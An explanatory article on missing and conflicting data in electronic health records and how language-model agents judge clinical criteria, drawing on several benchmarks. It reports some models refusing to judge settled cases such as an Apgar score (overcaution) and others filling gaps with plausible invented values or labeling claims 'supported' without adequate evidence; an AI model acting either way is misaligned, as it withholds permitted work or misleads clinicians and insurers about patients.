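Missing values often outnumber recorded ones in EHRs, according to *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records*. Clinicians order some tests only for particular illnesses, and patients who use several health systems leave gaps in the records of each. For a reviewer checking a criterion, there are five main possibilities:

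| Reason | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| It did not happen | The patient never had thyroid cancer | Ask the patient or the physician |
| Nobody tested for it | No one has measured the patient's eGFR this year | Order the test |
| It happened elsewhere | A surgeon at another hospital removed the thyroid | Request the other hospital's records |
| It is only in a note | A letter mentions "eGFR 28 last month" | Read the notes |
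| The search missed it | The eGFR result has a local code | Widen the search |

Searching the chart again can turn up an unread note or a missed code, but if the information is missing for another reason, the answer has to come from outside the chart.

An entry can also exist without the fact it should contain. Cuturrufo and colleagues give the example of a hemoglobin result marked "final" that has no value and gives "unknown" as the reason the value is missing. A program that only counts results would still count this one.

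### Silence as "no" or as "unknown"

A program can treat whatever the record doesn't mention as false, which logicians call the closed-world assumption, or as unknown, which they call the open-world assumption. The choice has different effects on the two gaps in the invented chart:

| Criterion | If silence means "no" | If silence means "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| C2: eGFR below 30 | The criterion fails, and a patient with untested kidney disease may be refused the drug | The insurer asks for a blood test |
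| D: no medullary thyroid carcinoma | The criterion passes, and a patient treated for the cancer elsewhere may get a dangerous drug | The insurer has to query almost every request, because few charts mention a rare cancer that the patient never had |

How much silence proves depends on how likely the fact was to begin with and how likely the search was to find it. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease before anyone looks at the chart, and *q* the probability that the search would find an entry if they did. If there are no false entries, then after an empty search

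$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

Here are three cases with invented numbers:

| Disease | *p* | *q* | Probability after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medullary thyroid carcinoma | 0.01% | 80% | 0.002% |
| eGFR below 30, this hospital does all the blood tests | 3% | 90% | 0.3% |
| eGFR below 30, another clinic does most of them | 3% | 20% | 2.4% |

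"No" is almost certainly right for the thyroid cancer, but mostly because the disease is rare. For the eGFR, the same empty search leaves eight times as much risk if another clinic does the testing. A program usually can't work out *q* from the chart, so someone has to know where the patient gets care.

### Why missing tests carry information

Clinicians tend to order tests for patients they are worried about, so whether a test was ordered is a clue to the patient's health. In *Biases in electronic health record data* (*BMJ*, 2018), Agniel, Kohane and Weber studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests (86%), having an order for the test was associated with the patient's odds of being alive three years later, regardless of the result.

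For 211 of those tests, patients who had them were less likely to survive. The other 22 were associated with better survival and included tests that doctors typically order at routine checkups. A missing test can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on the test.

Agniel and colleagues found that patients who were given a white blood cell count test had 1.45 times the odds of dying as patients who weren't, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Patients with a normal result at 4 a.m. were less likely to survive (85.4%) than those with an abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%) result at 4 p.m. Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 a.m. unless a patient is very sick. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

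Prediction models often use whether and how often a value was measured as a predictor. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* reviewed 36 articles on the subject, and in 24 of them the researchers gave the model a marker for missing values or a summary of how often clinicians took measurements. But Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, warns that such a model can fail once it is in use, because clinicians may order tests differently when they learn which ones affect its predictions.

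Language models don't seem to pick up this information unaided. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, gave Qwen3 models the laboratory results of 500 heart patients in intensive care and asked for each patient's risk of dying in the hospital. They scored the answers by log-loss, where *y* is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the predicted risk:

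$$\text{log-loss} = -\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

Lower is better, and answering 50% for everyone scores 0.693.

| What the prompt contained | 8B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tests that clinicians did | 0.618 | 0.533 | 0.595 |
| "Not measured" beside each missing test | 0.633 | 0.534 | 0.572 |
| The same, and a request to consider what the gaps might mean | 0.609 | 0.568 | 0.644 |
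| The same, and an explanation of what the gaps mean | 0.507 | 0.426 | 0.489 |

Marking the gaps made almost no difference, and asking the two larger models to interpret them made the predictions worse. All three models improved only when the prompt explained the gaps, for example by saying that leaving out a test on purpose suggests a stable patient. Part of that gain may have come from lower risk estimates for every patient, since the explanation presents gaps as reassuring. All three are small models from 2025, and larger ones may have learned more about why doctors order tests.

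In a criterion check, this kind of information is more useful for deciding where to look than for deciding the answer. Doctors usually measure kidney function at least once a year in people with diabetes, and this patient has had two HbA1c tests in the past 200 days. A missing eGFR therefore suggests the result is recorded somewhere else, not that the kidneys are healthy.

### Matched charts in PatientFlowSynth

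To test whether an agent can tell "no" from "unknown", researchers need charts that differ only in the evidence. PatientFlowSynth, which Cuturrufo and colleagues at Oracle published in November 2026, provides them. The researchers started with 225 synthetic patients and made 32 versions of each chart, which they used to build 18,000 tasks. Suppose the question is whether a patient received a vaccine at a particular visit. The chart then comes in four main versions:

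| What the chart contains | Correct label |
|---|---|
| A vaccination with the status "completed" | Supported |
| A vaccination with the status "not-done" | Refuted |
| No vaccination entry that counts either way | Insufficient evidence |
| Both a "completed" and a "not-done" entry | Conflicting evidence |

The patient and the question stay the same, and so does the hidden program that works out the correct label. That program sorts the relevant entries into a set *S* that supports the claim and a set *N* that refutes it, and then applies this rule:

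| | *N* is empty | *N* has entries |
|---|---|---|
| *S* is empty | Insufficient evidence | Refuted |
| *S* has entries | Supported | Conflicting evidence |

An entry's status determines which set, if any, it belongs to. For example, a diagnosis that a clinician has marked as refuted goes into *N*, while one marked "unconfirmed" goes into neither set. A final test result without a value also goes into neither. A chart can therefore contain an entry about the right subject and still not provide enough evidence.

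An agent achieves what the researchers call strict success only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It labels every claim correctly.
- It cites exactly the entries in an accepted set, with none missing and none added.
- It retrieved those entries during the task.
- If the task requires a complete search, a single tool response shows that it made one, with the right patient, codes, dates and visit.

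An agent can prove a conflict with two opposing entries, but it must complete the search before concluding "insufficient evidence", because any entry it missed could change the label.

### How a hint exposed lucky answers

In the main experiment, the agent had to find a visit before looking for the entries linked to it. The question referred to a "completed" visit, but the FHIR status for such a visit is "finished". The researchers ran 3,600 tasks twice with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, once as written and once with a hint that explained the right status.

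| GPT-5.6 Luna | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Strict success, all 3,600 tasks | 40.7% | 51.3% |
| Found the visit, 900 tasks with insufficient evidence | 73.4% | 100% |
| Correct label, the same 900 tasks | 49.2% | 29.3% |

The hint helped the agent find every visit, yet it gave far fewer correct labels when the evidence was insufficient. The researchers' counts show why. They ran the experiment again on 48 new patients, adding a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and the same pattern appeared:

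| Correct "insufficient evidence" labels | Visit not found, no hint | Visit found, no hint | Visit found, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, main experiment | 235 of 239 (98%) | 208 of 661 (31%) | 264 of 900 (29%) |
| Luna, repeat | 110 of 118 (93%) | 104 of 266 (39%) | 163 of 384 (42%) |
| Terra, repeat | 188 of 198 (95%) | 95 of 186 (51%) | 180 of 384 (47%) |

An agent that can't find the visit also can't find anything linked to it, so it reports insufficient evidence. In these tasks that happened to be the correct label, so the agent was right without seeing the relevant entries. When it did find the visit, it had to interpret those entries and was usually wrong. In the main experiment, it most often labeled a claim "supported" when the entries were too weak to count.

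The hint probably didn't make the model worse at interpreting entries. In the 661 pairs of runs where Luna found the visit both with and without the hint, its share of correct labels fell by 1.4 percentage points with the hint, which could easily be chance. This comparison doesn't prove the cause, because the visits Luna found without the hint may have been easier cases. Still, a test that scored only the labels would have given credit for failed searches. Under strict scoring, success on the 900 tasks rose from 18.6% to 24.6% with the hint.

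Strict success across all tasks also improved in the repeat, from 37.8% to 48.9% for Luna and from 35.9% to 80.4% for Terra. The hint made no clear difference for Claude Opus 4.8 (64.1% without it and 65.6% with it), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (18.2% and 14.6%) or Qwen3.8-27B (8.9% and 10.3%). Qwen already found the visit in more than 99% of runs, so the hint could do little to improve that rate.

An incomplete hint can lead to more errors. In another experiment, the researchers told the models which statuses make a test result usable, but not that the result also needs a value. With this hint, Luna wrongly labeled 15 of the 32 tasks with insufficient evidence as "supported", compared with 3 when it got an irrelevant note of the same length.

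The strict scores understate the agents' performance because the search requirement rejects some reasonable searches. When the researchers accepted equivalent searches, the hint raised Luna's score in the main experiment by 17.7 percentage points instead of 10.6.

### Stating the rules on real patients' records

The researchers also edited de-identified records from 74 real hospital patients to create the four evidence states. The questions were about laboratory tests and procedures. This time, every prompt stated which searches and citations the scoring required. Half of the prompts also gave the full rules for which statuses support a claim, refute it or do neither.

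| | Luna, without the rules | Luna, with the rules | Terra, without the rules | Terra, with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict success | 62.7% | 97.1% | 62.5% | 99.2% |
| All labels correct | 371 of 592 | 576 of 592 | 370 of 592 | 587 of 592 |
| "Insufficient evidence" correct | 1 of 148 | 148 of 148 | 0 of 148 | 148 of 148 |

The two models recognized insufficient evidence once in 296 attempts without the rules and every time with them. This change accounts for about 70% of the improvement in correct labels. Their searches were already complete in nearly every case, so better retrieval can't explain it. The models needed to be told the benchmark's conventions before they could apply them.

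Hospitals and insurers have conventions, often unwritten, about matters such as whether an unconfirmed diagnosis counts. Developers should therefore check whether a model had the necessary rules before they conclude that it reasons badly.

The result is weaker evidence about how the models would perform in a hospital. The researchers wrote the rules themselves and describe them as policies for the benchmark, not universal clinical definitions. Two clinicians independently labeled 24 of the synthetic cases. One matched the benchmark on 22 and the other on all 24, and both matched it on all nine cases with insufficient evidence. In an earlier review of 20 cases, however, a clinician raised concerns about all five with insufficient evidence, mostly because the display didn't make clear whether a fact was absent or refuted.

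The real records all came from one source. They lacked the status field that the rule needs, so the researchers had to leave out questions about diagnoses. The main experiment used only nine question templates and made the four evidence states equally common, which they wouldn't be in practice. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.6.

### Questions the database can't answer

Sometimes a fact is missing because the database has no place for it. To build *EHRSQL*, an early benchmark of questions about hospital databases, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) asked 222 staff at a Korean university hospital what they look up. Of the resulting 230 question templates, 56 can't be answered from the databases used. Some of these ask about a patient's next appointment, a signed consent form or a diagnosis from another department. Others, such as questions about a drug's effect, need outside knowledge. Unanswerable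 questions make up 33% of the validation and test sets.

The best of the early models learned to decline questions when its confidence was low, which raised the share of its answers that were correct from 64% to 89% on one of the databases. But the researchers knew that a third of the questions were unanswerable, and they set the confidence cutoff so that the model would decline a third. A hospital wouldn't know what share of its questions were unanswerable, so it couldn't set the cutoff this way.

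A 2024 competition based on the same kind of task penalized wrong answers directly. According to *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024), each question scored as follows:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{correct answer, or declined an unanswerable question} \\ 0 & \text{declined an answerable question} \\ -c & \text{wrong answer, or answered an unanswerable question} \end{cases}$$

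The penalty *c* depends on how reliable the system has to be. If *c* is 10, one wrong answer cancels ten correct ones. A system that declined every question would average 0.33 on a test where a third of the questions are unanswerable, so a positive score doesn't show that a system is useful.

The follow-up benchmark, *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025), has 4,200 items, of which 1,050 are unanswerable. For each item, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a question and a proposed database query and had to keep the query, correct it or reject the question.

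| Method | Unanswerable questions identified | Answerable questions wrongly rejected, where the query was already correct |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, correct or reject in one pass | 70.7% | 0.5% |
| Classify the question first, then check the query | 93.0% | 18.7% |
| One pass with checking, guided by the classifier | 86.8% | 2.2% |

The one-pass method recognized 98% of small talk but only 54% to 60% of questions about fields that weren't in the database. A database often contains related data that looks like an answer. In one example, a query for a patient's address returns the place the patient was admitted from. The model labeled some of the missed questions ambiguous instead of answering them, so those misses would cause less harm than the figures suggest.

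A question can also fit the database when the evidence needed to answer it is missing. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,486 pairs of questions built from the records of 365,000 hospital patients. One question in each pair has an answer, and the other differs in a single condition that the records don't meet. The record may be absent, its value may be missing or different from what the question assumes, or the records may not fit together as the question requires.

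In one example, a model is asked for the first insulin dose given after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0. The potassium result is from 10:00 and the only insulin dose mentioned is from 09:00, so no dose qualifies. If the model reports the 09:00 dose, the entry is real but it came before the potassium result.

| Model | Success when the evidence exists | Success when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
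| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% |

Across the larger models tested, average success fell from 62.2% to 37.9%. Not every failure was an invented answer. Qiao and colleagues gave credit for "no answer" only if the model's searches had shown which condition wasn't met, so a model that declined without checking also failed.

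Prompts that told the models to check their evidence helped only a little. When the evidence was missing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 6 percentage points and GPT-5.4 lost half a point. Training helped much more. Qwen3-14B improved from 12.1% to 70.4% when the evidence existed and from 5.9% to 62.6% when it didn't, though the training and test questions came from the same hospital database. The training rewarded "no answer" only when the model supported it with evidence, so the model couldn't earn rewards just by claiming that nothing was there.

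### When a missing fact doesn't matter

A missing fact matters only if it could change the decision. For example, doctors use the CHADS₂ score to estimate stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The score gives two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75. A score of two or more means high risk, so a patient who has had a stroke is at high risk even if the other four facts are missing.

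In general, let *S*min and *S*max be the lowest and highest scores that the missing facts allow, and *T* the threshold. The answer is settled if

$$S_{\min} \geq T \quad \text{or} \quad S_{\max} < T$$

and is open if the threshold lies between them, so that *S*min < *T* ≤ *S*max.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, tested eight models on 94 short cases based on 16 such scores. They tested each model only on scores it could explain correctly. The models were almost always right when they had complete information. The table shows how often four of them were right when facts were missing, with a plain prompt and with one that urged them to choose "unable to determine" if unsure.

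| Model | Settled cases, plain prompt | Settled cases, cautious prompt | Open cases, plain prompt | Open cases, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |

In a version of the test where the models reasoned step by step, they made 82% of their errors by filling in missing facts with plausible values. In one case, a patient had an inflamed pancreas, a condition that counts as severe at three points. The patient had no points so far, but four of the eight test results were missing. Gemini 3 Pro detected the gaps, estimated that three abnormal results were unlikely and answered "not met". That may be a good estimate, but the record doesn't establish that the condition wasn't severe.

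The opposite error was less common. GPT-5.2 refused to judge whether a newborn's Apgar score was normal because the baby's muscle tone was not recorded. The other signs already added up to seven points, which is enough to count as normal.

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing hasty answers inevitably increases unnecessary abstention, but their results for individual models don't fully support this. Llama 4 Maverick did become too cautious, but the cautious prompt improved the other three models in the table on open cases without making them worse on settled ones. With only about 30 cases of each type per model, the study could have missed small losses. Newer models have replaced all of those tested.

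The prompts also didn't specify whether an unmentioned condition should count as absent or unknown. In ordinary case summaries, doctors often leave out conditions the patient doesn't have, so some of these errors may come from another unstated convention.

### Justifying a claim of absence

An agent that claims something is absent has to search a stated scope completely and show where it looked. Citations alone can't justify the claim. Cuturrufo and colleagues point out that if an agent cites one unrelated test result, a program that reads only that result will agree that the evidence is insufficient.

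For the thyroid cancer, the record of a search could look like this:

```
Claim:        no entry about medullary thyroid carcinoma
Patient:      pat-1, records from this hospital system only
Period:       first entry to 2026-12-05
Searched:     diagnoses, procedures, family history,
              pathology results, all notes
Terms:        approved value set; "medullary", "MTC",
              "thyroidectomy", "calcitonin"
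Completeness: every page of results read, no failed queries
Not covered:  records from other hospitals
Result:       0 entries
```

Each line rules out one way the claim of absence could be wrong, except the line about other hospitals, which identifies the possibility that remains. FHIR servers often return long lists one page at a time, so an agent that reads only the first page hasn't completed the search. A failed query can look like an empty result if the software ignores the error.

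This search can justify the claim that the record has no entry about the cancer, but not the claim that the patient never had it, so the evidence state for the second claim is still "insufficient evidence". If the insurer decides that D requires only "no documented history", the completed search is enough. Otherwise, the insurer can ask the physician to confirm the history with the patient.

Similarly, a search can show that the hospital has no eGFR result from the past year, but not how well the patient's kidneys work. If the decision depends on C2, the insurer should ask for a blood test.

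## Conflicting entries

In the invented chart, the active metformin order seems to contradict the note that the patient stopped taking the drug after two weeks. The reviewer has to decide whether the entries really conflict and, if so, which one to believe.

### Where contradictions come from

Clinicians often start a new note from an old one, so a statement can reappear under a new date long after it stopped being true. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) measured this reuse in all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a US health system, wrote from 2015 to 2020. A word counted as a duplicate if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. Duplicates made up 50.1% of all words, and their share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Almost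 half of the duplicated text came from another author's note, so the person who signed a statement may not be the one who observed it.

The method misses paraphrases, so the true share may be higher, though some matches are probably standard templates. Steinkamp and colleagues didn't measure how much of the copied text was wrong. They regard copying as a sensible response to software that requires a new document for every visit, but warn that an error can spread to so many notes that nobody can correct them all.

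Contradictions have other sources too. A clinician who suspects type 1 diabetes may add it to the patient's problem list and forget to remove it after a test rules it out. A billing code for a "probable" diagnosis can also remain after the diagnosis is ruled out. Laboratories sometimes correct results they have already released. If the laboratory changed the patient's HbA1c from 7.9% to 7.3%, the Observation would have the new value and the status "corrected", but any earlier note that quoted the result would still have 7.9%. When a hospital merges records from several providers, each set has its own lists of drugs, allergies and diagnoses, which may date from different years.

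### Errors in medication lists

Medication lists are the best-studied example. *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden* describes interviews with 327 patients about their printed lists. About 10% of the prescriptions were no longer current, and 39.4% of patients had at least one outdated prescription. A third of patients had a duplicate on their list, and a third took a drug that was missing from it. A reviewer therefore has some reason to doubt a 14-month-old metformin order, even without a note about stopping the drug.

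Hospital records have similar problems. In *Medication-Related Problems in Liver Transplant Recipients in the Outpatient Setting*, a Dutch study, the hospital's list differed from what the patient took in 37 of 64 cases. Most of the differences were drugs missing from the hospital's list, such as an inhaler that a general practitioner had started. *Discrepancies in Electronic Medical Prescriptions Found in a Hospital Emergency Department* reports that the electronic prescription record matched actual use for only 35.5% of patients.

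The highest rate, in *Medication Discrepancies and Regimen Complexity in Decompensated Cirrhosis*, partly reflects a strict definition of discrepancy. Patients' accounts and the record differed on 79.4% of 919 drugs, but many of these differences concerned only dose or frequency. Only 45% of the drugs were missing from one of the two sources, with 298 missing from the record and 119 from the patients' accounts.

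Stopped drugs stay on lists partly because stopping one takes several steps. A clinician has to end the order in the clinic's software, and the pharmacy has to learn of the change and update its own system. *CancelRx implementation*, a study of electronic cancellation messages, reports that clinics have traditionally told pharmacies by phone, by fax or in a note on a new prescription. It cites a finding that pharmacies later dispensed up to 5% of the drugs prescribers had stopped. *CancelRx case study* cites another finding, that stopped drugs accounted for 41% of the differences between clinic and pharmacy lists.

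### Notes compared with tables

In *EHRCon*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured how often notes disagree with the structured data in the same hospital's record. Annotators took 4,101 items, such as blood counts and drug doses, from 105 notes in MIMIC and looked for each in 13 database tables. They labeled an item inconsistent if any detail, such as the value or the date, didn't match.

In total, 1,168 items (28%) were inconsistent. The rate was 38% in discharge summaries and about 20% in physicians' and nurses' notes, perhaps because clinicians write discharge summaries at the end of a stay, when some of the events are days old. Either source can be wrong, so the labels don't indicate which one is correct.

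Many of the discrepancies would not affect a criterion. About 56% concerned time. More than half of those, or about a third of all the discrepancies, were differences of one hour, which the researchers suggest could be caused by a software fault and which would hardly ever matter for a 90-day window. Some of the others may come from changes made to protect patients' privacy before the data were released.

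### Four kinds of disagreement

Two entries can differ for reasons that call for different responses:

| Kind of disagreement | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Change over time | HbA1c was 7.1% in May and 7.9% in October | Use the result that falls within the criterion's time window |
| Difference in definition | One list includes every drug with an open order, and another includes only drugs the patient takes | Apply the policy's definition |
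| Recording error | A note has an HbA1c of 79%, and the laboratory reported 7.9% | Check the original result and correct the note |
| True conflict | On the same day, a nurse wrote that the patient takes metformin daily and a physician wrote that the patient stopped months ago | Report the conflict and ask the patient or the pharmacy |

The evidence state "conflicting evidence" should apply only to true conflicts. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 750 chart-audit cases, tests whether an agent defers when the record can't support a single conclusion.

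Differences in wording and timing can make conflicts look far more common than they are. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 27,552 mentions of drugs in clinic notes with the same patients' structured medication histories. Only 16.7% had an exact match at the same visit. The figure rose to 90.2% when a match could also be the same ingredient or a drug of the same broad type, within 30 days of the note.

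The looser test can hide real disagreements, because two different diabetes drugs may count as a match. It also ignores what the clinician wrote about the drug. Jiang and colleagues point out that agreement on a drug's name doesn't show agreement on whether the patient started or stopped it. For example, a note that the patient stopped metformin would match an active metformin order. A language model produced most of their list of mentions, and only 582 of the 1,000 audited were clearly valid.

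### Three rules for the metformin case

The metformin order and the note differ mainly in definition, since "active" describes the order and "stopped" describes the patient. But a program or reviewer that reads "active" as "taking it" will see a conflict and need a rule to settle it. Three simple rules are possible:

| Rule | Conclusion about metformin | A case where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
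| Trust the newest entry | The patient stopped, because the note is later than the order | A still later note includes "continues metformin 500 mg", copied from before the patient stopped |
| Trust the structured field | The patient is taking it, because the order is active | This one, because nobody ended the order |
| Trust the most direct witness | The patient stopped, because the patient knows best and told the clinician | The patient confused metformin with another tablet |

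The first rule fails because a note's date shows when someone signed it, not when someone last checked each statement in it. A program could instead date each statement by its first appearance. The ten-word method that Steinkamp and colleagues used could help find that appearance, but "continues metformin 500 mg" is four words long, so the method would detect the copy only if the clinician had also copied the surrounding text.

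The second rule gives the wrong answer about metformin, but it works much better for laboratory results. These values usually go straight from the laboratory into the structured field, whereas a clinician may mistype them in a note.

The third rule depends on the claim. The laboratory is the best source for an HbA1c result, and the pharmacy for whether a drug was supplied. Usually only the patient knows whether they took the tablets, but patients forget. Some of the 119 drugs that the cirrhosis patients didn't mention may have been outdated entries, and others may have been drugs they forgot, but the count doesn't separate the two. A patient who wants the new diabetes drug also has a reason to overstate how long they took metformin.

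An insurer could therefore set a separate order of precedence for each type of fact. For C1, it could ask for the pharmacy's records whenever an order and a note disagree. A single 30-day supply in 14 months would support the note. Regular refills would suggest that the patient had restarted the drug or was collecting tablets without taking them, and the insurer would have to ask which.

### Whether models notice a contradiction

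In *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026) at the health company Verily tested whether models can detect when a patient's statement doesn't match the record. They combined real text-message conversations between 26 patients and their health coaches with 243 invented ones, each introducing a discrepancy with a synthetic FHIR record. For example, a patient might say they had stopped a drug that the record listed as active. The system kept patients' statements separate from the record and had a model compare the two, instead of letting the latest statement overwrite the older one.

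| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged a discrepancy, given an accurate summary of the patient's statements | 84.4% | 73.3% |
| Flagged a discrepancy, after extracting the statements itself | 70.8% | 56.4% |

The newer model did worse because it was less likely to flag a problem. Both models lost accuracy when they also had to extract the statements. In some cases, GPT-4o merged a remark about a drug into a general statement about lifestyle and dropped the drug's name. A system that summarizes notes before checking them could lose the metformin note in the same way.

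These figures probably overstate how well models detect conflicts. The models were instructed to look for discrepancies, and flagging any discrepancy in the conversation counted as a success. Most of GPT-4o's 205 detections were of information missing from the record, and only 29 were classed as contradictions. Models also overlook conflicts within the record itself. Cuturrufo and colleagues report that the PatientFlowSynth errors reviewed by clinicians included two sets of conflicting test results that a model had labeled "supported".

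### Which source models favor

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open models a series of 16 risk readings and a written summary that pointed to the opposite conclusion. The models had to predict whether the next reading would be high or low, and only one source was right. All four Qwen3 models favored the numbers, while Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B relied more on the text. If larger models differ in the same way, two insurers with identical policies could reach different decisions about the metformin order only because they use different models.

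When the sources covered different periods, the models followed the newer one fairly reliably. The newer source was always right in this test, so the models could succeed by always trusting it. That rule fails in health records when a newer note repeats outdated text copied from an older one. The models were worse at discounting a source marked as incomplete or corrupted, and they did worst when a forecasting tool contradicted the evidence. The Qwen3 and Gemma models often followed the forecast, and their accuracy was close to zero when the evidence came before the forecast in the prompt.

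In the first test, nothing in the prompt showed which source was right, so the results measure which source the models prefer more than their ability to identify the correct one. The models also had no option to report a conflict. They are all much smaller than the leading models, and the data were synthetic.

### Order and repetition

The order of the entries can also change the answer. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), six open models answered biomedical questions using one correct document and one that contradicted it. Reversing their order changed 11.4% to 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. Carletti and colleagues also found that the last source usually had more influence. Sorting a chart by date helps with questions about time, but these results suggest it also gives the newest entry an advantage unrelated to its reliability.

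In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in a different setting. They split 1,050 published case reports into single observations and showed these one at a time to nine models. After each observation, the model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. Changing the order of the early observations changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases. This was partly because models that answered early had seen different evidence in each version, but outcomes often differed even when a model had waited for all the evidence it needed in both. An agent that searches a chart in steps could be affected in both ways.

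Repetition should count for little when every copy goes back to one observation. Suppose a clinician is three times as likely to write "takes metformin" if the patient takes it as if they don't, and the odds start out even. With *n* independent notes, each with a likelihood ratio *L*,

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ independent notes} = \text{prior odds} \times L^n$$

Four independent notes raise the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%. One note and three copies of it leave the odds at 3 to 1, or 75%. A reader who treats the copies as separate observations will be far too confident.

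Models react to repetition, but it is less clear that repetition misleads them. Feng and colleagues inserted either a repeated observation or irrelevant text into each case. Neither added information, but the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, had a model summarize the records of 300 hospital stays to test the effect of copied text. Adding copied text until it made up half the record barely changed the quality of the model's summaries. Adding the same amount of AI-written summaries instead of copied extracts lowered the accuracy of the model's summaries by about half a point on a five-point scale. However, the copied text generally agreed with the rest of the record, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a record contains twelve copies of an outdated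 sentence and only one correction.

The researchers also inserted an unsupported diagnosis into one note as an unconfirmed possibility. The diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of the summaries when it was a common companion of the patient's main disease, and in 16.1% when it wasn't. The model almost always described it as only possible, and ordinary quality scores didn't reveal the problem. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases judged 14 of the inserted diagnoses to be truly unsupported, and seven of those 14 appeared in the summaries. For criterion D, a stray "possible medullary thyroid carcinoma" could be copied from one AI-written note to the next until several notes appeared to support it.

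### Methods that improve detection

*Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder successor to EHRCon, with 8,042 items from 105 notes. Checking an item may now require interpretation, such as deciding whether a series of measurements fits a clinician's description of the patient. The paper's system, EHR-Inspector, divides a note into topics, works out the date of each event and labels it past, active or planned. It then checks only the active events against the tables, because the tables mostly cover the current hospital stay. This keeps it from treating an old illness or a future plan as a contradiction. Without that filter, precision fell from 72% to 63%.

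The researchers compared it with CheckEHR, the system they had built for EHRCon, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for both. Their recall is the share of all items that a system both finds and labels correctly. Most items are consistent, so the last column shows roughly what a system would score if it found every item and called all of them consistent:

| Type of note | CheckEHR | EHR-Inspector | Calling everything consistent |
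|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 49% | 77% | 58% |
| Physicians' notes | 28% | 80% | 84% |
| Nurses' notes | 38% | 73% | 83% |

EHR-Inspector is clearly better than CheckEHR, but these scores don't show how many contradictions it finds. Only its score on discharge summaries is high enough to prove that it caught a substantial share of the contradictions there. Its most common error was reaching a conclusion before searching the tables thoroughly. Gemini 2.5 Flash has since been superseded, and a newer model may search more carefully.

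Checking the evidence before accepting an answer also seems to help. Feng and colleagues built software that verifies the observations a model cites before letting it submit a diagnosis, and accuracy rose by 12 to 51 percentage points across five models. *When Evidence Conflicts* combined each model's confidence with a separate detector of conflicting documents to decide which questions the model should decline. When the wrong document came first, accuracy on the questions the models answered was 3.6 to 14.4 points higher on average than with confidence alone.

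A simpler check would be to run each case twice, with the entries in opposite orders, and send the case to a person if the answer changes. This would double the computation needed to read the chart, and it would miss cases where the model favors the same wrong entry both times.

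## Combining criterion judgements into a decision

Answering the question about metformin settles only one part of one criterion. The insurer's decision must combine A, B, C and D, and a decision for a large trial may have to combine dozens of criteria. Each extra criterion is another chance for an error, though not every error changes the decision.

### How errors add up

Suppose a policy has ten criteria and a system judges each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten judgements are right is

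$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

With accuracy *p* and *n* criteria, the chance is *p*ⁿ:

| Accuracy per criterion | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

To get all ten right for 95% of patients, the system needs an accuracy of about 99.5% on each.

Real errors are rarely independent, because one fault can affect several criteria. A wrong reference date shifts every time window, and a program that can't read local codes may miss every laboratory result. When errors fall in the same patients, more patients have none. With ten criteria and 95% accuracy on each, the share of patients with no errors could range from 50%, if no patient has more than one error, to 95%, if every patient with an error has all ten judgements wrong.

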